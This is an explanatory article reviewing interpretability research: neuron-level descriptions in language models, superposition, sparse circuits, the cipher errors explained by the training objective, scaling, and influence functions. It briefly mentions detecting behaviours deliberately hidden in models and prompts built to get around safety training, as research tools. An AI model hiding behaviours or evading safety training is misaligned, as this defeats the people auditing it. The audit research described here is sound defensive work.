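The 90% depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". He treats this as one job that branched out, but another rater might count two. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the rater considers. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated jobs turned out to be predictions that the next word is "boat", which his tool had missed because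 it analyzed only the preceding text.

Cammarata openly says that he gave a figure mainly because early readers felt lost without one, and that he cares more about why things share a neuron. The improvement since 2023 is probably real, but the models, the tools and the standard of success have changed, so the figures cannot show how much of it comes from the models.

### Testing descriptions by prediction

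In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that methods for explaining networks are prone to the same mistake. They note that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. The plausibility of a neuron's description is therefore weak evidence that the description is correct.

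Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, asked for more than that. They all work at Goodfire, and they include Cammarata. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model. Such a model divides its MLPs into many small ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The group first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2, that would be a rise to 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the right token from about 13.5% to 12.8%. This addresses a concern from InceptionV1, where the curve neurons' strong activations were easy to describe but weak ones were far more common. In this model, most of the weak activations have little effect on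 the loss.

They then traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use it, and grouped each neuron's activations into *modes* by function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect. The group accepts that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used it to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy, and to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing an ablated neuron's strong activations with these estimates undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The model also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus.

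The written texts are the most convincing evidence, because a wrong description would be little help in composing them. The 95% is less impressive because random text seldom has anything to do with a given neuron, so even a rough description can rule most of it out. For example, a neuron for Colorado also responds, rarely, to tornadoes, and a description that left out the tornadoes would do almost as well on this test.

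### Many inputs, one effect

Most early work judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the output. Dunlap works at Anthropic, and Shone did the research in its fellowship programme. Much of the case against interpreting models through their neurons came from Anthropic, so commercial interest is less likely to explain their conclusion than it is to explain Goodfire's.

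One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to a question about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it pushes the model towards the word "John". The neuron seems clearly polysemantic if only the topics of the questions are considered, and an automated description of the inputs that activate it did not mention John.

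Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This figure is not directly comparable with Cammarata's because it is a share of cases rather than neurons. The finding also relies on the J-lens, a method that converts an internal direction into the words it makes more likely. The J-lens averages the model's sensitivities over many token positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their work, also from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, offers a corrected version.

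The pair also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. A researcher who has worked out what w means in one layer can therefore often use the same interpretation in others.

Facts were harder to explain. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. Each neuron may therefore be easy to interpret, but no single one explains why the model knows the fact. The backup heads in GPT-2 small caused a similar problem.

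### Superposition between the neurons

Even if MLP neurons mostly represent single features, superposition could still occur in the residual stream, which carries information between them. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026), an independent researcher, expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a model that is close to full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. There is also more need for compression in the residual stream.

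Linsefors also cites a measurement by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), a group based mainly at Goodfire that included Linsefors. They broke a language model's parameters into separate working parts and found fewer active parts in the MLPs than neurons, so these MLPs at least did not seem to need more parts than neurons.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have not abandoned superposition. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, still took neurons to be polysemantic. They also described a problem that would remain even if researchers had perfectly readable units. The direct link between two units is the match between the direction that one writes to the residual stream and the direction that the other reads:

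link = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

where w is the written direction, r is the direction read, and d is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. With far more units than dimensions, many of these links cannot be zero, even between units that have nothing to do with each other. Turner and colleagues call links that are useless or harmful *interference weights*. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many links went unused across millions of tokens because the features at their two ends were never active together.

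A person who understood every neuron and diagrammed their connections would therefore include many connections that play no part in the model's behaviour. Researchers can identify these false links by intervening on the model or recording which neurons are active together, but not from the weights alone.

### How many neurons each token needs

Goodfire's figures for weak activations came from one model. In late November, inneratom-ai, an account that gives no affiliation, published results for 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six were mixture-of-experts models, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. For each model, the test found what share of neurons had to be kept on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the increase in Goodfire's experiment.

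In Google's Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number of neurons is the share multiplied by the total:

smallest model: 0.379 × 37,000 ≈ 14,000
largest model: 0.215 × 1,330,000 ≈ 286,000

The total number of neurons grew 36-fold while the share needed fell by less than half, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. The share would have had to fall to about 1% to keep that number at 14,000.

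| Dense family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

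The number of neurons needed per token rose with model size in every family, though more slowly than the number of parameters. But the 2-billion-parameter Granite model needed more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, so differences in design or training can outweigh a threefold difference in size.

These counts may be too high, because setting activations to zero can itself do harm and the neurons with the strongest activations aren't necessarily the ones with the most effect. The counts may also understate the effect of size. Before this dispute, Bushnaq warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the same change in output can hide more damage in a larger model. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might make an obvious difference, while GPT-4 might still predict the most common tokens fairly well with only 5% of its circuits. If so, a fixed limit on the loss allows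 more of a larger model's computation to be removed.

The reply also questions whether neurons in mixture-of-experts models are as selective as they look. An expert's neurons look unusually selective when researchers test them only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the effect comes from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, in which the choice of expert depends less on what the token is. But it did extend Goodfire's test to an expert that processes every token, which Goodfire had left alone. The model then kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

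### Legible parts and a graspable whole

Goodfire's claim and the reply are compatible. Cammarata says a person can understand most neurons individually, while the reply counts how many the model uses at once and leaves the 90% figure for a later study. If every neuron had a perfect description that took one minute to read, reading the descriptions needed for a single token would take about six working weeks for the smallest Gemma 3 model and more than two years for the largest.

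In Zerilli's terms, such a model would be intelligible piece by piece but not fathomable as a whole. Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, bases his argument about size in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) on the same limitation. Readable neurons don't refute that argument, but they do weaken the separate claim that a large network's parts have no meaning people could grasp.

The neuron counts show that parameters are a poor measure of the kind of size that matters to Søgaard. Nobody can keep the smallest Gemma 3 model's 14,000 neurons in mind, so by his standard it is already as opaque as the largest. The difference matters to researchers with software that can summarise thousands of neurons, because the largest model has about 20 times as many to summarise.

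### Fewer neurons for a narrower question

Keeping nearly all of a model's predictions intact is a demanding standard, and people usually want to know something narrower, such as why a model wrote "are" instead of "is". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that answering such a question takes far fewer neurons. They work at Transluce, a research group, and two of them also work at Stanford University.

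They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the verb should be plural, and measured how far the logit for the right verb form exceeded the logit for the wrong one. They then replaced every neuron outside a chosen circuit with its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's lead − baseline) / (full model's lead − baseline)

The baseline is the lead with all the neurons averaged. If the full model's lead is 5, the circuit's is 4.8 and the baseline is 1, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 95%. The researchers also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit's neurons and keeping the rest, which should remove the lead. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests.

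The count of 200 is much smaller than the counts for whole predictions partly because this test only compares "is" with "are". Neurons that help to predict a verb of some kind contribute equally to both, so they don't affect the comparison. Replacing activations with their average also disrupts the model less than setting them to zero.

Arora and colleagues also found a flaw in earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features. Researchers had often measured an MLP's output, which mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better estimate of each neuron's effect as well, the circuits were about as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

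The researchers then asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their program found 257 important neurons, and they chose 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups. The groups had roles such as "Texas" and "say a capital" and matched those in Anthropic's graph of Haiku, although the model and the units were different. Changing a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 similar questions, the researchers could usually change the answer from the capital to the state by adjusting a single neuron.

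A person can follow an account based on 23 neurons, but 234 others also contribute, and Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large to interpret easily. Even when the list of important neurons is short enough to read, there can be too many connections between them to follow. For the verb task, the team needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

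### Training a model to have fewer connections

If the connections are the problem, developers could train models with fewer. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, does this by forcing most of a language model's weights to zero during training. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that performed adequately were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Ablating a circuit's few components badly damaged performance even with the rest of the network intact, so the model relied on them.

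*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this from circuits to single weights. Many non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in the dense models. One of the dense models, Pythia-70m, has only 70 million parameters, so even a model that is small by current standards can have weights that nobody can interpret individually.

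The sparse and dense language models both learned by predicting the next token, so the difference between them comes from how many connections training leaves in place, not from the source of the targets. This fits ARC's experience with its 432-parameter network, in which the densely connected neurons were the hardest to explain. Søgaard acknowledges that dependencies between parameters make dense networks more complex, but under his test for opacity, networks are opaque because of their size.

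Sparse models retain only some of the ability to model language, so they cannot yet replace the models people use. OpenAI's researchers therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that convert the activations of each into those of the other. A computation can then use some layers from each model. A researcher might use the sparse model to explain the dense one, but, as with a transcoder, the sparse model could get the right result in a different way from the dense model.

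### The texts that explanations have to cover

How hard a model is to explain may also depend on the data. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a version of this argument in response to Goodfire's work, focusing on the text researchers use to test an explanation. A description of a neuron may predict its behaviour on ordinary web pages, but researchers study a model's insides to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. A useful explanation should therefore predict more than a person could by just reading the prompt.

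The post suggests several harder kinds of text. In one, the model has to learn the rules of a randomly generated process from a list of observations in the prompt, so it can't rely only on what it memorised in training. Others include strings of random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If neurons have different effects on these texts, the 95% and 73% would overstate how well people understand them.

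Bommasani and colleagues' argument about separate mechanisms gives a reason to expect the breadth of the training data to matter too. But data cannot be the only influence. The study of individual weights included a sparse and a dense model, both trained on simple stories, and the weights of dense models were still much harder to explain.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides some evidence that descriptions of neurons remain useful on more difficult text. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons according to what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training.

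## GPT-4's cipher errors, explained by its training objective

Researchers can explain some of what a language model does without examining its neurons. In 2023, a group at Princeton University predicted which coded messages GPT-4 would fail to decode, based on little more than the fact that it had learned to predict the next word. The predictions were largely right, but the group never varied the training objective, so the experiments could not show that the objective caused the errors.

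### Lillicrap and Kording's proposal

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn to understand such code in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they classify a photograph as "cat" or "dog". Lillicrap and Kording therefore propose understanding networks through their objective, learning rule, architecture and data. The first three fit into a few equations, but the data contain more images and labels than anyone could take in.

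Lillicrap and Kording doubt that anyone can describe the trained weights briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid losing by following three rules. Nobody has found such a short list for the board game Go. They think recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network has to store these facts to use them.

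Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a good description of a trained network would let people write a working network without training it. The OpenAI group later set the weights of InceptionV1's curve detectors by hand, so Lillicrap and Kording were too pessimistic about parts of networks, though nobody has done this for a whole image classifier.

Their alternative also leaves out some details of what a network learns. Two networks trained on modular addition with the same code but different random seeds used different frequencies, and no one could have predicted those frequencies from the code alone. An explanation based on the objective is useful only if it predicts something specific.

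### A prediction from Bayes' rule

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived such predictions for language models. They call their approach *teleological*, meaning that it explains a system by the problem it developed to solve, which for a language model is predicting the next word of internet text.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular in online forums for hiding spoilers. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a coded text stands for a particular message:

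P(message | code) = P(code | message) × P(message) / P(code)

P(code) is the same for every candidate message, so only the other two terms matter. P(message), the *prior*, is how probable the message is as a piece of text. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, P(code | message), the *likelihood*, is 1 for the right message and 0 for all others, and the prior makes no difference. But a network's estimates are imperfect, so it assigns some wrong messages a small likelihood and can output one of them if it is much more probable as text than the right message.

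Suppose the message is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", and a model considers "own" 500 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence. Its imperfect knowledge of the cipher gives "owl" a likelihood of 0.95 and "own" a likelihood of 0.01. Then

own : owl = (0.01 × 500) : (0.95 × 1) = 5 : 0.95

and "own" gets 84% of the probability that the two words share. If the model knew the cipher better and the likelihood of "own" were 0.001, "owl" would win with 66%.

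The numbers are made up, but GPT-4 did make this mistake. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of a set of ordinary sentences to a similar but improbable one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both restored the probable word more often than they gave the improbable one, which was correct. The account predicted the particular wrong answer as well as the failure, so this is good evidence for it. The group claims only that the models' behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates a prior and a likelihood, not that the models calculate them.

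*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) applies similar reasoning to false answers in general. It treats how often things occur together in the training text as a prior that can outweigh the evidence in the prompt.

### Probable messages and familiar ciphers

To test the effect of the prior, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made a second, less probable set by replacing some of the words, and a third, very improbable set by shuffling the words of the second, which gave sentences like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". They encoded all three sets in rot-13. GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

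They also predicted that a model would do better on tasks that are common in its training text, because it would have learned their likelihoods more precisely. In C4, a public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages correctly with each of these shifts and less than 3% with any other. It almost always failed on a shift of 2, which a person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 could surely undo.

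| Task for GPT-4 | Contrast | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | Probable or improbable message | 51% or 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Probable or improbable result | 97% or 53% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | Shift of 1 or 2 | 82% or 2% |
| Forming an acronym | First or second letters | 76% or 3% |
| Multiplying and adding | Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula or a similar one | 33% or 0% |
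| Sorting words | Alphabetical or reverse order | 80% or 32% |
| Sorting numbers | Ascending or descending order | 82% or 80% |

GPT-4 was much worse at sorting into reverse alphabetical order than into alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times more often in C4. It was about equally good at sorting into ascending and descending order, which are mentioned about equally often, so sorting backwards is not hard in itself.

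McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Every model except Gemini did unusually well with a shift of 13, though Claude 3 could also handle some rare shifts. When GPT-4 could barely decode a message, it often produced a famous quotation. For example, it decoded a message about a doctor of humanities as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian account predicts this too, because a model that can't identify which messages fit the code can rely only on the prior.

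### What the experiments varied

The researchers changed the message while keeping the cipher the same, which is an intervention on the input. They also controlled statistically for length and for the probability of the coded text. This is strong evidence that the probability of the right answer affects GPT-4's accuracy.

The evidence about common and rare ciphers is weaker. Changing the shift from 13 to 12 makes the cipher rarer, but it might also change other things. For example, rot-13 is its own inverse, because two shifts of 13 bring every letter back to where it started. A model that has learned to encode it has also learned to decode it, which is not true of any other shift. This might explain some of the advantage of 13 over 12, but not GPT-4's success with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues also had to use C4 as a stand-in for GPT-4's training text. In C4, 13 is by far the most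 common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text might have a different mix of forums and tutorials.

A direct test would change how often something appears in the training data. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does this with names, to see which shortcuts a model learns, and when, for questions such as which of two countries is larger. Larger countries tend to appear more often in OLMo-2-13B's training text (the correlation is 0.62 on logarithmic scales), so a model could do fairly well by choosing the country it has seen more often.

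All the models in the cipher experiments learned by predicting the next word, so the experiments did not test the effect of changing the objective. McCoy and colleagues compare their reasoning to biologists' explanation of why Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds, have better spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried seeds. That explanation is convincing because it compares the two birds. The cipher study lacks an equivalent comparison, such as a model that learned from the same text by filling in missing words, as BERT did. In the 2024 paper, McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences, and that any statistical learner would probably do better on common tasks. The experiments therefore support attributing the errors to statistical learning from text more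 than to next-word prediction in particular.

They also don't establish the mechanism. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) came closer by having GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 got 70% of common words right but only 26% of nonsense strings. Accuracy mostly fell as the shift moved away from 0 or 26, as if each step along the alphabet, in the shorter direction, brought another chance of error. But accuracy jumped at 13, which requires the most steps. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic was not the obstacle.

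In 55 of 100 trials with common words and a shift of 13, GPT-4 got at least one letter wrong along the way but still gave the right word at the end. With a shift of 4, this happened in 34. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for a shift of 13 the model may also have a direct, memorised route from the code to the answer. Directly testing this would require GPT-4's weights, which are not public. However, Llama 3.1 showed similar trends and its weights are public, so researchers could use activation patching to look for the two routes there.

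### Intended functions and by-products

The Bayesian argument applies equally to a classifier trained on labels. Suppose nine in ten of its training photographs show cats and the rest show dogs. If a blurred photograph fits both classes equally well, the classifier should give "cat" a probability of 90%. If the photograph actually shows a dog, answering "cat" is the same kind of mistake as reading "owl" as "own", and it has the same source, because both kinds of training use the same loss.

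Supervised networks and unsupervised foundation models differ in how much a person can infer from the training objective about what the network is for. Anyone can work out from ImageNet's list of classes what InceptionV1 is supposed to do and when it has failed, though not how it classifies images.

A language model's training objective specifies only a distribution of text, so listing the model's abilities in advance would require knowing which of the many patterns in that text it would learn. For example, GPT-4 could learn to decode rot-13 because forum users had posted hints written in it.

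When GPT-4 writes "own" instead of "owl", it fails at the decoding task the user set, but "own" is an excellent prediction of how a sentence about someone's bridge would end. Explaining such errors by the training objective is particularly helpful because they look bizarre only if one assumes that the model was trained to decode.

### What changes when training rewards right answers

Training with rewards can make a guess that is excellent under the pretraining objective a bad one. Suppose developers continue training a model on ciphers, with a reward of 1 for the exact message and 0 for anything else. If the answer is "owl", the reward for "own" is then 0, however common the phrase "their own" may be. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes this change from reducing prediction error to maximising reward as a possible reason for the improved reasoning of OpenAI's o1, released in 2024.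 After such training, we can no longer predict the model's behaviour from the pretraining objective alone.

All the models in the original cipher studies had some post-training. McCoy and colleagues set post-training aside, conjecturing that pretraining matters more because it makes up much more of the training process. But the amount of training is an unreliable guide to its effects, because a fairly short period of post-training can teach a model to refuse requests it would otherwise have completed.

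o1 was a good opportunity to find out what rewards would change. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that it did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. With the most probable messages, it decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and with less probable messages it again did better with a shift of 13. It also used far more tokens of hidden reasoning to decode the rare cipher, even when it was just as accurate.

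McCoy and colleagues take both results as support for their approach. They attribute the improvement to the rewards and the remaining sensitivity to next-word prediction. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because the same two causes could also have explained an improvement in o1 that was twice as large or half as large. A stricter version would predict how much a given amount of reward training should reduce the effect. Researchers could test it by giving the same ciphers to copies of one model saved before, during and after post-training.

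Tests on later models are less direct. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports that, in the most favourable of three conditions, GPT-4o got 36% of natural texts and 20% of random texts exactly right with a shift of 12. This fits the prediction about probable answers. *CipherBank* (2025) found that reasoning models generally outperformed chat models on nine ciphers. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 25.9%, compared with 9.9% for the chat model DeepSeek-V3, but R1's scores on individual ciphers ranged from 0.4% to 73.3%. The ciphers differ in difficulty as well as in how common they are, so this range does not isolate the effect of training frequency.

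In April 2026, Invent with Python (2026), a programming site, gave several chatbots a rot-13 instruction to reply with the name Christopher. OpenAI's Instant 5.2 did so after seven seconds. But this was an easy test, with a single ordinary message in the most familiar cipher, and the strongest current models may make too few mistakes on such simple ciphers for any effect of probability to show. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) avoids this problem by using questions with no right answer. It gives Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings and asks which shift produced each one. Every shift is equally plausible, so a consistent preference for some shifts would reveal the model's prior.

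### Predicting the loss and predicting abilities

The objective is also what makes one thing about larger models easy to forecast. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give the usual formula for how the loss L depends on the number of parameters N and the amount of training data D:

L = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and A and B are constants. For the models that led to Chinchilla, α was about 0.34, so using ten times as many parameters would cut the second term to about 46% of its size. Developers can fit such a curve to small models and use it to estimate a larger model's loss before training it.

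However, the loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not predict which abilities a model will gain. Many researchers have claimed that some abilities emerge only in larger models, while smaller ones do no better than chance. Chinchilla's ability to answer multiple-choice questions looks like an example, since only the largest version did better than chance.

Others dispute whether such jumps are real or come from how people measure success. A test that counts a message as right only if every letter is right can make steady progress look sudden. If a model decodes each letter of a 30-letter message independently, then

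90% accuracy per letter gives 0.90³⁰ ≈ 4% of messages right
95% gives 0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%
99% gives 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

Counting only exact matches can hide large differences between models. In one condition in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters both got no natural texts exactly right, but GPT-4o's character error rate was 51% and the Llama model's was 97%.

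Single-word answers can also change abruptly. In the "owl" example, the probability of the right word rises smoothly as the likelihood of "own" falls, but a model that always outputs its most probable word switches from wrong to right when that likelihood drops below 0.0019. Chinchilla's choice of a letter might hide a similar gradual change. Measuring the probability of the right answer would show whether it does.

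The metric cannot fully explain the differences between small and large models, because Huang and colleagues found differences in the loss itself. They trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks. One was modular addition using random tokens in place of numbers, and the other was deciding which of two such tokens comes first in a hidden order. They varied how often the examples appeared, from about 1,000 in each batch of training data to one in every ten batches, and kept everything else the same. Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better, and could also solve examples they had not seen in training.

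This is the intervention on training frequency that the cipher studies lacked. Huang and colleagues also explain why size helps. In a simplified network, they proved that each feature's usefulness is its task's frequency multiplied by its importance to that task, and that a network with room for N features does best by keeping the N most useful. Suppose a common task makes up 85% of the data and a rare one 15%, and each has a main feature with importance 1 and a minor one with importance 0.25:

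common task: 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 and 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 0.21
rare task: 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 and 0.15 × 0.25 ≈ 0.04

A network with room for only two features uses both for the common task. More training does not help the rare task, because updates from the common one keep overwriting what the network has learned about it. With room for three, the network can also keep the rare task's main feature. The OLMo models behaved as if something similar were happening. Their performance got worse when the researchers inserted the same total number of examples in widely spaced bunches, which gave the models more time to forget.

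Their explanation uses all four things Lillicrap and Kording wanted people to study, and it makes predictions that experiments can test. But it doesn't let anyone forecast when a model will learn a natural skill such as decoding a shift of 12. That would require a measure of the skill's complexity and a count of how often the skill appears in the training text, which is hard to get because people can word the same task in so many ways.

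The simplified networks learned through supervised learning, from numerical targets that the researchers supplied, while the OLMo models learned by predicting the next token. Both kinds of network had to be larger to learn rare tasks, so this obstacle to predicting what a network will learn does not come from the lack of labels.

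## Tracing behaviour to training data

The training objective helps to explain why GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl", but not which web pages led it to do so. Researchers could test whether a particular document mattered by removing it, retraining the model and seeing what changed. Testing every document would take one training run per document, so they usually estimate the result instead. They have applied one kind of estimate, the influence function, to both image classifiers trained on labels and language models. It proved unreliable in deep image classifiers before anyone tried it on a language model with billions of parameters, so a lack of labels cannot be the main reason behaviour is hard to trace.

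### The influence function

Removing a training example means reducing its weight in the loss to zero. The influence function estimates the effect of removal from the effect of a very small change in that weight. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) introduced it to deep learning.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over N examples. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε. The quantity to minimise becomes

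(1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At the old minimum, the average loss has a slope of zero, but the extra term has a slope of ε∇L(z, θ). (The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss on z changes with each parameter.) The parameters therefore shift by some amount Δθ until the slopes cancel. A matrix called the Hessian, H, records how quickly the slope of the average loss changes as the parameters move, so after the shift that slope is about HΔθ. Setting HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) to zero gives

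Δθ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The change in any output f is the change in the parameters multiplied by the output's sensitivity to them:

Δf ≈ −ε ∇f(θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

To remove z, set ε to −1/N.

Take a model with one parameter that predicts y as θx, with the loss ½(θx − y)². Its training examples (x, y) are (1, 2), (1, 2), (2, 4) and (2, 9), and the best θ is 3. The gradient of the loss on the last example is (6 − 9) × 2 = −6, and the Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5. The estimated effect of removing that example is

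Δθ ≈ ¼ × (1/2.5) × (−6) = −0.6

The estimated θ is therefore 2.4, which lowers the prediction for x = 5 from 15 to 12. Retraining without the example gives a θ of 2 and a prediction of 10. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because removing a quarter of the data is not a small change. With 100 copies of each example, the estimate and retraining both lower θ by 0.0060 when one copy of (2, 9) is removed.

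The derivation does not depend on where the targets come from. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) notes that z can be a labelled input or a stretch of text. The derivation also assumes that the loss is shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point, and that training has reached it. But the loss of a deep network has many low points, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them.

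### Dogs, fish and handwritten digits

Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a network with only 2,616 parameters that classified handwritten digits. They chose a digit it had misclassified and found the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on that error. They then removed each image in turn, trained the network further, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and measured changes in loss.

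They also compared two classifiers that had learned to tell dogs from fish: Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with only its last layer retrained, and a simpler method that compared images pixel by pixel. Both recognised the same photograph of a fish. The simpler classifier depended on training images with similar pixels, while the images that helped Inception most shared the distinctive markings of clownfish. Some photographs of dogs also helped Inception recognise the fish. The labels were the same for both classifiers, so nobody could have learned about these differences from them.

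In another experiment, Koh and Liang used the formula to choose a training image and alter it too slightly for a person to notice. Retraining with the altered image flipped Inception's answer for 335 of 591 test photographs. This is good evidence that the estimates can identify real causes. However, they trained only the last layer, which gives a bowl-shaped loss, the case the theory covers.

### Deeper networks and different seeds

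Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison with retraining on larger image classifiers. For the handwritten digit with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.95 in a small network and 0.24 in the 50-layer ResNet-50. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it was below 0.15 for both photographs they tried. Leaving out weight decay also lowered the rank correlation, from 0.97 to 0.51 in a tiny network for classifying irises.

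The ImageNet result may reflect the retraining as much as the estimate. One photograph among 1.2 million has little effect, and the network was still changing. When Basu and colleagues trained it for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679, easily enough to hide the effect of a single training image. They suggest removing groups of images instead.

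K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, found that retraining gives unstable estimates of influence even with very little data. They trained small networks on 1,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones. For each test image, they measured the influence of every training image by removing it and retraining, then repeated this from different random initial parameters. The two sets of influences had an average correlation of 0.04. When they changed only the order of the data, the correlation was 0.11. Influence functions did no better, with correlations of 0.02 and 0.07.

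This result illustrates Søgaard's point about incremental training on one of the easiest labelled tasks. The ease of the task may partly explain the result. If hundreds of images teach a network what a zero looks like, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, and any difference that remains is mostly due to chance.

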